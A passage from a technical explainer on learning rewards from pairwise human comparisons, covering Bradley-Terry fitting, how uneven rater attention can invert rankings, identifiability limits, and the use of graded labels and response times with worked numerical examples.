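The converse also holds. If every cycle sums to zero, a researcher can set one option's reward to 0 and find any other option's reward by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons that links the two, because every such chain gives the same answer. In the running example with coin tosses, the cycle's sum is 0.89 + 2.28 − 2.65 = 0.52.

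Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a starker example, a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. The log-odds are log 2 for each pair and sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, around the cycle. An embedding that represents two of the responses as identical removes the cycle, but it forces a predicted share of one half where the true share is one third. A more detailed embedding corrects that error and brings the cycle back. In their experiments on three real preference datasets, embeddings of intermediate size often had the lowest total loss.

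Shares can pass the test even when the fitted reward is wrong. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the uneven noise in the table above, the shares pass because the log-odds add up (1 + 3 = 4), but the fit returns rewards of 4, 3 and 0. Shares also pass if each response has a fixed advantage unrelated to its quality. For example, if raters favour a tidy layout by the equivalent of 2 units of reward, the fit adds those 2 units to the response's reward and may rank it above a better one.

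Failing the test doesn't prove that attention varies between pairs either. Suppose two raters agree on rewards of 4, 3 and 0, and each rater's reliability is the same on every pair, 2 for one rater and 0.5 for the other. Each rater's own shares pass the test, but their pooled shares fail it, with a cycle sum of about 0.64. Pooling raters who want different things can also cause a failure.

The test also needs cycles of compared pairs. A dataset with a single comparison per prompt has none.

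### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Xing shows that uneven attention can make Bradley-Terry fitting rank two options wrongly even if, for every pair, most raters are right. The example has three options, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. Attention is ε on A against B, 5ε on B against C and ε/2 on A against C, where ε is a small positive number. Multiplying each pair's attention by its reward gap gives log-odds of ε, 5ε and ε, all in favour of the better option.

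Let x and y be the fitted rewards of A and B, with C's reward set to 0. The score equations require each option's expected wins to equal its observed wins. For small log-odds t, the logistic probability is approximately 1/2 + t/4. If raters see every pair equally often, the equations for A and B become

(x − y) + x = ε + ε

(y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε.

These simplify to 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so the fit ranks B above A.

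The result doesn't depend on ε being tiny. With ε at 0.4, the exact fit gives about 0.98 for A, about 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 75.2% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 72.8% |

Raters easily see that B is better than C. A is better than C by twice as much, but raters find that difference hard to see. B therefore wins more of its comparisons overall (64.1%) than A does (59.9%). In a balanced design the fitted order follows these win rates, so the fit ranks B above A.

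Under the linear equations, the fit ranks B first if the log-odds of B over C exceed the log-odds of A over C plus twice the log-odds of A over B. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and attention is equal on both of A's pairs. Attention on B against C would then have to be more than four times as high for the fit to rank B above A. If A's reward were only 1.1, that threshold would fall to 1.3 times, although confusing A and B would matter less because their rewards would be nearly equal.

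Counting inconsistent comparisons ranks the three options correctly. When ε is 0.4, the order A, B, C contradicts 30.7% of answers, and the order B, A, C contradicts 37.3%. Swapping A and B changes only how many of their direct comparisons are contradicted, and A wins 59.9% of those, so the size of B's lead over C doesn't matter. More generally, if there are no defaults and attention is above zero, the better option in every pair wins more than half of their comparisons.

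Defaults remove this protection. In the same example, a default of 0.5 in B's favour would lower the log-odds of A over B from 0.4 to −0.1. B would win 52.5% of their comparisons, and counting would also rank B first. A default of that size is most likely to reverse the majority when the better option's advantage is hard to see.

### What any method can learn from the answers

More flexible models don't solve the problem, because many combinations of reward, attention and default predict the same answers. As Xing shows, a researcher can choose any rewards and any levels of attention, then set each pair's default to

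log-odds − attention × reward gap.

This reproduces every share exactly. A prior can favour one explanation over another, but that preference comes from the prior, not the answers.

Ruling out defaults helps identify the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them. Any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair can reproduce the choice shares if attention on each pair equals the log-odds of the choice divided by the reward gap. In the reversal example with ε at 0.4, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit perfectly if attention is about 0.004 on both of A's pairs and 2 on B against C.

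Low attention also makes each answer less informative, even when the researcher knows how much attention raters paid. If p is the choice share, the Fisher information in one answer about the reward gap is

attention² × p(1 − p),

which is at most attention²/4. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a quantity. Halving attention means that raters must give about four times as many answers for the same precision near an even split.

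Xing also derives a minimum number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better. Suppose the researcher knows that the options' rewards differ by 1, but not which is higher, and wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. The researcher then needs at least 4 answers if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of answers is enough.

These results complicate the common rule of showing raters pairs in which the two options are equally likely to win. In the standard model, answers to those pairs are the most informative about the reward gap. But if the split is even because no rater noticed the difference, the answers carry no information about the reward.

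### Evidence from chatbots and rotated bars

Xing applied the cycle-sum idea to the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier. From a larger set of 57,477 votes, Xing dropped the ties (31%) and kept 74 pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes each. Xing then divided the log-odds into a part that some set of scores could reproduce and a cyclic part that none could. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares.

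Chance alone produces some cyclic variation. In 2,000 datasets simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. The p-value for the real votes was 0.008. The result also held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and adding pairs with few comparisons weakened the result further. The conclusion therefore depends partly on leaving out nearly a third of the votes.

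The votes are evidence against a single score for each chatbot, but they don't single out uneven attention as the cause. They combine different visitors and prompts, which could also explain the result, since a chatbot that is better at coding may be worse at poetry. No individual three-way cycle stood out after accounting for how many Xing examined.

In Xing's other case study, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known and Xing could estimate each person's attention from how steeply their choices responded to the gap. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, and with no default, the least sensitive person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

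Looking at one bar for an extra second went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in quality. This resembles a default, but people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it. The study measured differences between people, including in eyesight, and doesn't show that attention varies by a similar amount between pairs of chatbot answers. It does suggest that attention could vary between pairs when the data combine raters who judged different pairs.

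### When any reward can explain the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the general problem of inferring what people want from what they do. They model a person as having a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The observed behaviour π equals p(R), so a researcher who knows π perfectly still has to work out both p and R.

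Any reward R can explain any behaviour π, because the researcher can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system that maximises its inferred reward could do at least half as badly as the worst possible case, and that behaviour alone can't rule this out.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices does not rule out absurd ones. One measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. In one absurd explanation, the reward is zero and the planner always produces the observed behaviour. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did at every moment. A short program can construct either from the behaviour, so neither is much more complex than the simplest possible explanation.

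They also conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, reversing both parts of the correct explanation gives another of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite but plans so badly that they behave the same way.

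In the reversed explanation for comparisons, A, B and C have rewards of −4, −3 and 0, and raters usually choose the worse option. Xing excludes this explanation by requiring attention to be zero or positive. Few people would object to that requirement, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about what people want or how rational they are that observations alone can't establish.

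Observing more situations may not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports earlier work in which combining several environments narrowed the range of possible rewards, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this needn't work when the person's irrationality is unknown. Similarly, showing raters more pairs adds little information about reward gaps if their attention can vary freely from pair to pair.

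*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states the result as an inequality, in which uncertainty about the reward and planner together is greater than uncertainty about behaviour. It also assumes that the planner and the behaviour are enough to deduce the reward. That is too strong for comparisons between options with certain outcomes, because raters who never err reveal only how they rank the options.

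### Can modest assumptions help?

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about the planner and reward, together with enough data, will be enough to learn rewards, and later work gives some support for this. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient who may be ill. If the doctor always knew who was ill, their decisions would be compatible with any probability threshold for treatment between 0 and 1. Uncertain cases can reveal how likely illness must be before the doctor treats it. The paper finds that researchers can often still estimate preferences when the decision-maker doesn't follow the best rule.

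Other researchers specify the likely mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers preferences while allowing for errors such as false beliefs. In one experiment, 50 people saw several episodes of someone choosing where to eat. Most inferred, as the model did, that the person preferred a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. They didn't assume that the most frequent choice was the favourite. Their agreement with the model suggests that they made similar assumptions, but it doesn't prove those assumptions are correct.

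Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that a person's behaviour improves over time. They prove that some methods can then infer the reward with guaranteed accuracy, but that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. For comparisons, the most relevant assumptions are about how noise varies between pairs and what changes it.

### Equal noise within a rater

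If a rater pays the same attention to every pair and has no defaults, the log-odds of their choices are proportional to the true reward gaps. We can then identify the ratios between gaps from the choice shares, which gives B's position between A and C.

Researchers can test this assumption by calculating cycle sums for each rater separately, but each rater has to judge the same pairs many times. The test would detect the uneven attention in Xing's reversal example, where the sum is 5ε, but not in the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and log-odds of 1, 3 and 4.

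Equal noise is a reasonable approximation when the options differ in similar, visible ways. It is least plausible when some answers contain hidden errors, because a rater who easily spots bad grammar may miss a false step in a proof. The assumption also doesn't put different raters' rewards on a common scale. One person may have stronger preferences than another or may choose more carefully, so a researcher who wants to average rewards across people needs a further assumption.

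### Asking again

Asking the same question repeatedly measures the choice share more accurately, but Xing points out that it still reveals only the product of attention and the reward gap. If a rater chooses each option half the time, with independent errors, two answers will match 50% of the time whether the options are tied or the rater can't see the difference. In general, if p is the probability of choosing one of the options, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the match rate provides no information beyond p.

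Asking the same people again is more useful when raters are evenly split overall. If everyone repeats their earlier answer, random noise didn't cause the split. Half the raters may consistently miss an error, or the two halves may want different things. Asking again can't distinguish these explanations unless the raters learn something in between.

### Options of known value

A researcher can use a known difference in value to measure the noise. Suppose A beats B in 73.1% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 1. The researcher then adds a bonus worth 1 unit of reward to B and repeats the comparisons. If A's share falls to 50%, the bonus has changed the log-odds by 1, so the noise scale is 1 and the original gap was 1. If it falls only to 62.2%, the change is 0.5, so the noise scale is 2 and the original gap was 2.

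The bonus must not always accompany the same response, or the researcher can't separate it from that response's own reward. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for a model that subtracts a known margin from each reward gap and applies one noise scale to every comparison for a prompt. The scale is identified if and only if no set of fixed adjustments to the responses' rewards could produce all the margins. A single comparison can never meet this condition. Most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses, so the researchers estimate the scale from features that prompts share and don't claim that their estimate equals the true noise.

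In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use known thresholds instead of bonuses. They assume that a rater's impression of each response follows a normal distribution whose mean is the response's reward r and whose standard deviation is s. Comparisons can't determine the unit of r and s, so the researchers add two anchor questions about individual responses, asking whether the response is better than a low threshold τ₁ and whether it is better than a high threshold τ₂.

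Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores for the two shares of "yes" answers, meaning the number of standard deviations by which r exceeds each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3. If a response passes the low one 97.7% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so r = 3 and s = 1. If it passes the low one only 84.1% of the time and the high one still 50%, then z₁ = 1, so r is still 3 but s = 2.

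Fang and colleagues tested the method on simulated responses whose rewards and noise they knew. They trained models on 10,000 examples and averaged the results over 20 runs. The model with anchors recovered the rewards and noise better than a model with variable noise but no anchors, and it predicted choices better than both that model and Bradley-Terry fitting. Its results improved with more anchor labels and worsened when up to 40% of the labels were corrupted, but it still outperformed the version without anchors. The simulation was designed with known thresholds and the same noise in the anchor answers as in the comparisons, so it shows that the method works under those conditions.

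Real chatbot answers don't come with known values, so Fang and colleagues took anchor labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. On one collection of comparisons, anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry fitting. On another test, PPE-P, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The baseline models didn't use the extra labels, so the gain on RewardBench may come from information in the judge's labels about which answers are good, rather than from separating reward from noise.

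People may also disagree about where an anchor's threshold lies, a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid. Anchors don't reveal hidden errors either, because raters who miss a false step when comparing two answers will probably miss it when judging one alone. Both kinds of question then lead to the same inflated reward for that answer. With a cash bonus, raters may notice the money but not the error. The estimated noise scale and the estimated gap would then both be too small for the hidden difference.

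### Changing attention without changing reward

A researcher could also change how carefully raters look at the same responses by randomly giving some raters more time or a tool for checking facts. If two responses are tied and raters have no default, the share choosing each will stay at one half. If the share moves towards one response, that response is probably better for a reason that raters had missed.

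Suppose extra time raises the share choosing one response from 55.0% to 88.1%, which changes the log-odds from 0.2 to 2. If the default stays the same and attention has risen, the change shows which response is better but not how large the reward gap is. A gap of 4 with attention rising from 0.05 to 0.5 would give the same shares as a gap of 2 with attention rising from 0.1 to 1. If attention can't exceed 1 and there is no default, the gap must be at least 2.

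This approach requires changing something that affects only attention. Shortening a response may make its errors easier to find, but it may also make the response better or worse. Changing the raters may also change the reward, though Liu, Lu and Sun assume that age and education affect reliability but not reward. Randomly assigning extra time avoids this assumption. A checking tool, however, could still influence raters by highlighting some flaws and not others. Xing leaves experiments that change attention to future work. The study of rotated bars found that response times gave information about the size of the gap that single choices did not.

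## How can comparison strength be measured and used?

Researchers can measure comparison strength by asking raters how much better the winner was or by timing how long they take to choose. They can use either measure to estimate reward gaps that the choices leave unclear, if they have a model of how a gap affects the strength rating or response time. Both measures are noisy, though, and response times have worked much better in simulations than on real comparisons of chatbot answers.

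### From a reward gap to a graded label

Suppose a rater must rate the first response as much better, slightly better, slightly worse or much worse than the second. In an ordered-response model, the rater's impression of the difference equals the true reward gap plus random noise, and fixed thresholds determine which label each impression gets. With thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, any impression above 1.5 is labelled "much better".

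If the noise is logistic with a scale of 1, the chance that the impression exceeds a threshold t is σ(gap − t), where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 gives these probabilities:

| Label | Impression | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 1.5 | σ(−0.5) | 38% |
| Slightly better | 0 to 1.5 | σ(1) − σ(−0.5) | 35% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to 0 | σ(2.5) − σ(1) | 19% |
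| Much worse | below −1.5 | 1 − σ(2.5) | 8% |

The first two rows add up to 73%, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 1. The model therefore makes the same predictions as Bradley-Terry about who wins, and it also predicts the label.

Statisticians have long used such models for survey answers and star ratings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply one to reward models. They estimate the thresholds together with the reward and add a middle band for responses that are about equally good. If that band ran from −0.5 to 0.5, a rater would answer "about the same" 24% of the time when the two responses had equal rewards and 20% of the time when their rewards differed by 1.

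Graded labels help most when the reward gap between two responses is wide. Once one response wins nearly every time, another win adds little information about the gap's size, but the proportion of "much better" to "slightly better" labels still changes with the gap. If the researcher knows the thresholds between labels, a graded answer carries about 1.5 times as much information about the gap as a plain choice when the gap is 1, and about four times as much when the gap is 4.

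Strength labels provide information about gaps even when a rater never errs. In the running example, such a rater with a threshold of 1.5 would call A slightly better than B, and B much better than C. The gap between B and C must therefore be larger than the gap between A and B, so B is closer to A than to C. If the rater only chose the better option in each pair, B could be anywhere between A and C.

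The estimates can still grow without limit. If every predicted gap falls in the right band, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than one always improves the fit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty that keeps the estimates finite.

On held-out comparisons, their models predicted a label within one level of the rater's about 85% of the time. How good that is depends on the number of levels. With the four labels in the table above, always guessing "slightly better" would be within one level 92% of the time.

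### The same words from different raters

Raters may disagree about what "much" means. The three raters below all see a gap of 1 with the same noise, but they differ in how large the gap must look before they say "much".

| Threshold for "much" | Much better | Slightly better | Slightly worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 35% | 19% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 61% | 25% | 2% |

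All three raters choose the first response 73% of the time, but the rater with the lowest threshold says "much" in 80% of answers and the rater with the highest in 14%. The rater with the highest threshold would need a gap of 3.5 to say "much better" as often as the rater with the lowest does at a gap of 1.

If a model uses one set of thresholds for all raters, this difference in vocabulary can appear as a difference in reward. If the generous rater judged mostly code and the strict one mostly poems, the estimated reward gaps between pieces of code would be too large. Separate thresholds for each rater would solve this, but estimating them takes many labels per person. One person's labels also vary, as the three-day retest described earlier showed.

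In theory, fixed thresholds can also separate a near tie from a careless judgement. Suppose 55% of raters choose the first response in both cases, and the threshold for "much" is 1.5. In a near tie, with a gap of 0.2 and a noise scale of 1, 37% of raters will answer "much" in one direction or the other. When raters are careless, with a gap of 4 and a noise scale of 20, 96% will.

Real raters probably don't behave like this. Someone who misses a hidden error is more likely to find two responses about equal than to imagine a large difference. Raters may also say "much" only when they feel sure. If their thresholds grow in proportion to the noise, the labels depend only on the gap divided by the noise scale, just as the choices do, so they don't resolve the ambiguity.

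### Margins and weights

Developers have mostly used strength labels by adjusting the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three versions. Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a margin, making the loss

−log σ(winner's reward − loser's reward − margin),

with one set of margins running from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better". Another version multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight, such as 3 for the strongest label and 1 for the weakest. The last replaces each label with a target probability, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest. Those targets correspond to reward gaps of 2.9 and 0.6.

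Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these comes from a model of how people assign labels, so developers have to pick the numbers by hand. The choice affects the fitted gaps. The table below shows what each loss would estimate for a single pair with unlimited answers if raters followed the ordered-response model with a threshold of 1.5.

| Loss | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 3 |
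|---|---|---|
| Ordered-response, correct thresholds | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Margin of 1.5 for "much", 0 for "slightly" | 1.63 | 4.34 |
| Weight of 2 for "much", 1 for "slightly" | 1.17 | 3.41 |

The margin stretches the small gap by 63% and the large one by 45%, so it changes their ratio as well as the unit. The weights distort the gaps less here, stretching them by 17% and 14%.

Giving an answer a weight of 2 has the same effect as recording it twice. If every answer about a pair is labelled "much", doubling all their weights doesn't change the choice share, so the fitted gap for that pair stays the same. Weights matter more when many pairs share parameters, because the model then fits the strongly labelled pairs more closely at the expense of the others.

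NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared these losses on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Models trained from scratch scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. Starting from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings raised these scores to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The published version (Wang et al., 2025) adds that a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's approach scored 94.1 and ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

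Weights did best in both comparisons, but in the second they beat the next-best loss by only about a point or less. RewardBench tests only the order of two responses, so the result doesn't show which loss gives the most accurate gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their learned thresholds match or beat the hand-set losses on several benchmarks, but these also mainly test order.

### Which preference is stronger?

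Researchers can show a rater two preferences and ask which is stronger, instead of asking for a label. In the running example, they would ask whether A's lead over B is greater than B's lead over C. The answer doesn't depend on what the rater means by "much". With enough answers about a varied set of options, researchers can work out the relative sizes of the gaps between them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, these comparisons determine the reward up to its zero point and unit.

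Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use the gap in the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(gap in the stronger preference − gap in the weaker preference).

During each update, training treats the weaker gap as a constant, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The two preferences can concern different prompts, so the method also provides information about how gaps compare across prompts.

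They tested the idea with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the implied reward of a response depends on how much more likely training has made that response. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models, and treated the difference between two responses' scores as the true gap between them. For each original preference, they used two comparisons between preferences.

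| Training method | Correlation with true gaps | Accuracy on choices | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.29 | 71.2% | – |
| True gap as margin | 0.34 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| True gap as weight | 0.34 | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Preferences paired at random | 0.36 | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Each preference paired with weaker ones | 0.24 | 80.0% | 57.8% |

A separate reward model decided the wins in the last column. Pairing each preference with weaker ones gave by far the best accuracy but the lowest correlation with the true gaps, and the resulting model's responses won less often than those of the model trained with random pairing. Chittepu and colleagues found that this design classified more weak preferences correctly but did worse on strong ones. So accuracy on choices can be a poor measure of how well a model has learned the gaps. Margins also did better than weights when judged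 on generated responses, whereas NVIDIA found the opposite on RewardBench.

In these tests, the labels followed the scores exactly. In a further test, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged which preferences were stronger, using 5,000 original preferences. Random pairing still produced the best responses, with a win rate of 62.2% compared with 56.9% for margins. But weighting the loss did slightly better on accuracy (64.0% against 63.0%) and on correlation with the true gaps (0.15 against 0.14). Neither test used human raters, who would have to read up to four responses per question. Comparing strengths may be easier for them than choosing a label, but the experiments don't test that.

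### Gathering evidence until a decision

Recording response times requires no extra work from raters. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices and response times together, treats a decision as evidence accumulating over time. The evidence starts at 0 and moves at an average rate d, called the drift, which represents the reward gap. Random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time pushes it up and down. The rater chooses the first option when the evidence reaches the barrier a, and the second when it reaches −a.

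Let Y be +1 if the rater chooses the first option and −1 otherwise, and let T be the decision time. The evidence at the moment of decision is a × Y. It also equals d × T plus the accumulated noise. The noise averages zero, even though the stopping time is random, because the rater can't see future noise when deciding to stop. Taking averages of both expressions gives

a × mean(Y) = d × mean(T), so mean(Y)/mean(T) = d/a.

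The mean choice divided by the mean decision time is therefore proportional to the reward gap.

A similar argument gives the choice share. The quantity e^(−2d × evidence) starts at 1, and its average stays at 1 because the noise raises it exactly as fast as the drift lowers it. If p is the share choosing the first option, then

p × e^(−2ad) + (1 − p) × e^(2ad) = 1,

and solving for p gives 1/(1 + e^(−2ad)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2ad. It follows that the mean choice is tanh(ad) and the mean time is a × tanh(ad)/d.

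With barriers at ±1, the drifts are half the reward gaps in the running example. Without coin tosses, the model predicts the following.

| Pair | Drift | Choice share | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| A over C | 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |

The last column correctly places B 75% of the way from C to A. Times are especially useful when one option nearly always wins. Increasing the drift from 2 to 3 raises the choice share only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but cuts the mean time by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

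Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, tested the ratio on three datasets of human choices and response times. They estimated each participant's drift and barrier, then simulated an algorithm that had a fixed amount of that person's time to find their favourite option. In all three datasets, the algorithm picked the wrong option less often when it used response times as well as choices. Concentrating on near ties did worst, although it is often good advice when researchers have only choices. Near ties take the longest to answer and can't be identified in advance.

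### Reading, interruptions and care

A recorded response time includes time spent on things other than deciding, such as reading. If reading adds 0.5 to every time in the table and the researcher doesn't subtract it, the gap between A and C appears to be 3 times the gap between A and B instead of 4 times. Li and colleagues found that leaving this extra time in made little difference to their simulations, but they assumed it was constant for each person. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that for language tasks it may depend on the text. Raters would then appear to have weaker preferences about longer responses because those take longer to read.

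Interruptions can distort the estimate more. Suppose a rater answers 100 times about A and B, and one answer takes 60 units of time because the phone rang. The mean time rises from 0.92 to about 1.5, and the estimated drift falls from 0.5 to about 0.3. Capping very long times limits the error, but the researcher has to choose the cap.

Slow answers may also come from careful raters, whose barriers are further apart in the drift-diffusion model. Moving the barriers from ±1 to ±2 raises the share of comparisons in which the rater picks A over B from 73% to 88%, and the mean time from 0.92 to 3.05. The ratio of mean choice to mean time halves, so the careful rater seems to have a weaker preference. Bradley-Terry fitting errs in the opposite direction, doubling the estimated reward gap because the careful rater makes fewer errors.

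Combining the two estimates removes both errors. Half the log-odds of the choice share equals a × d, and the ratio equals d/a, so their product is d². For the careful rater the product is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, and its square root is the correct drift, 0.5. The same calculation can distinguish some careless judgements from near ties. A near tie with drift 0.1 and barriers at ±1 gives a 55% share, as does a careless judgement with drift 1 and barriers at ±0.1, but the careless rater answers 100 times faster.

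This works when raters hurry, but not when they can't see the difference between the responses. Raters who can't see a false step in a proof gather evidence slowly, as they would if the two responses were almost equally good, so they take about as long and disagree about as often. Response times can't distinguish these cases without other evidence of how visible the difference was.

### Learning the order without a noise distribution

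The calculations so far assume the drift-diffusion model. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise. The result still requires that the noise averages zero and that people answer faster when they perceive a larger difference.

Under those assumptions, choices alone can mislead. Suppose a rater perceives A as better by 1 60% of the time and B as better by 3 the other 40%. The average difference (A minus B) is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B has the higher reward even though the rater chooses A more often. Response times can help detect this, because the rater is faster when choosing B.

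Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a weaker version of first-order stochastic dominance, a standard way of comparing two distributions. Their condition holds if, by every possible deadline, A has been chosen at least as often as B. A's reward is then at least as high as B's. This works because the answers that arrive before a deadline are the ones where the perceived difference was larger than some amount. If A leads by more than any given amount at least as often as B does, the average difference can't favour B. In the example, the earliest answers all favour B, so the condition fails and A's 60% majority doesn't establish which reward is higher.

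Reading time matters less here because a delay that is the same for every answer about a pair shifts the times for both choices equally, so it doesn't affect the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that standard random-utility and drift-diffusion models always produce data that meet the condition.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that nobody has compared directly. A rater perceives a gap larger than the true one in half of all comparisons, so the time by which the winner has received half of all the answers corresponds to the true gap. An earlier time means a larger gap. If A reaches that point against C sooner than B does, A must have a higher reward than B. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, as in the Fechner model, response times can predict choice shares for new pairs. Both uses compare times across pairs, so the researcher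 has to remove differences in reading time.

### One answer and one time per pair

With a single answer per pair, researchers can't calculate a mean choice or a mean time for each pair. Sawarni and colleagues instead train one model to predict the mean time from the responses and another to predict the reward gap. A simple approach minimises

(Y − predicted gap × predicted mean time)²,

but an error in the predicted time then goes straight into the gap. If the true drift is 0.5 and the model predicts a mean time of 1.10 instead of 0.92, the fitted gap is 0.42.

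Their orthogonal loss adds a correction:

(Y − (T − predicted mean time) × preliminary gap − predicted gap × predicted mean time)².

The preliminary gap is a rough estimate, such as one from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. With a preliminary gap of 0.45 and the same wrong prediction of 1.10, the fitted gap is 0.49. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two preliminary errors, so it is small if both are modest.

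When the reward is a simple weighted sum, they show that the variance of a choice-only estimate of reward gaps grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their estimate grows much more slowly. For repeated answers about one pair with barriers at ±1, their formulas imply that the choice-only estimate needs about 1.2 times as many answers for the same precision when the drift is 0.5, about 7 times as many when it is 2, and about 34 times as many when it is 3.

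Sawarni and colleagues tested the loss on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 image comparisons. It gave lower errors than the choice-only loss throughout. But they generated the choices and response times for the image comparisons with a drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model to set the gaps. None of the experiments used real response times, so they show only that the method works when people behave exactly as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

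In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make a stronger claim for response times. They study a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that must learn a new person's reward from examples in its input. They prove that it can fail to learn this reward even with unlimited binary choices, and argue that adding response times solves the problem.

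The reason is that the mean choice isn't proportional to the gap. With barriers at ±1, quadrupling the drift from 0.5 to 2 only about doubles the mean choice, from 0.46 to 0.96. The paper's simplified network multiplies an average of the choices by fixed weights, so it can't be right in both cases. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives a value that is proportional to the gap. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't share the network's limitation. Because the paper assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, such fitting would recover the new person's reward from enough varied choices.

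### Ranking strengths within comparable groups

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, uses response times without needing a formula for them. It sorts comparisons into groups where times should be comparable, such as answers by the same rater to prompts of similar length. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, assuming only that faster answers tend to mean stronger preferences. A slow rater's times are never compared with a fast rater's, and a long interruption only moves one comparison to the bottom of its group.

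The method then fits the reward gaps to these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. Every ranking ends with an extra item whose strength is fixed at 0. Suppose a group contains two comparisons, with a gap of g₁ for the faster one and g₂ for the slower one. The probability of the ranking is

e^(g₁)/(e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂)/(e^(g₂) + 1).

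The extra item favors positive values for both gaps, meaning that the chosen response has the higher reward. In the running example, suppose a rater picks A over C quickly and A over B slowly. The true gaps of 4 and 1 give this ranking a probability of 68%. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so researchers can mix timed and untimed answers.

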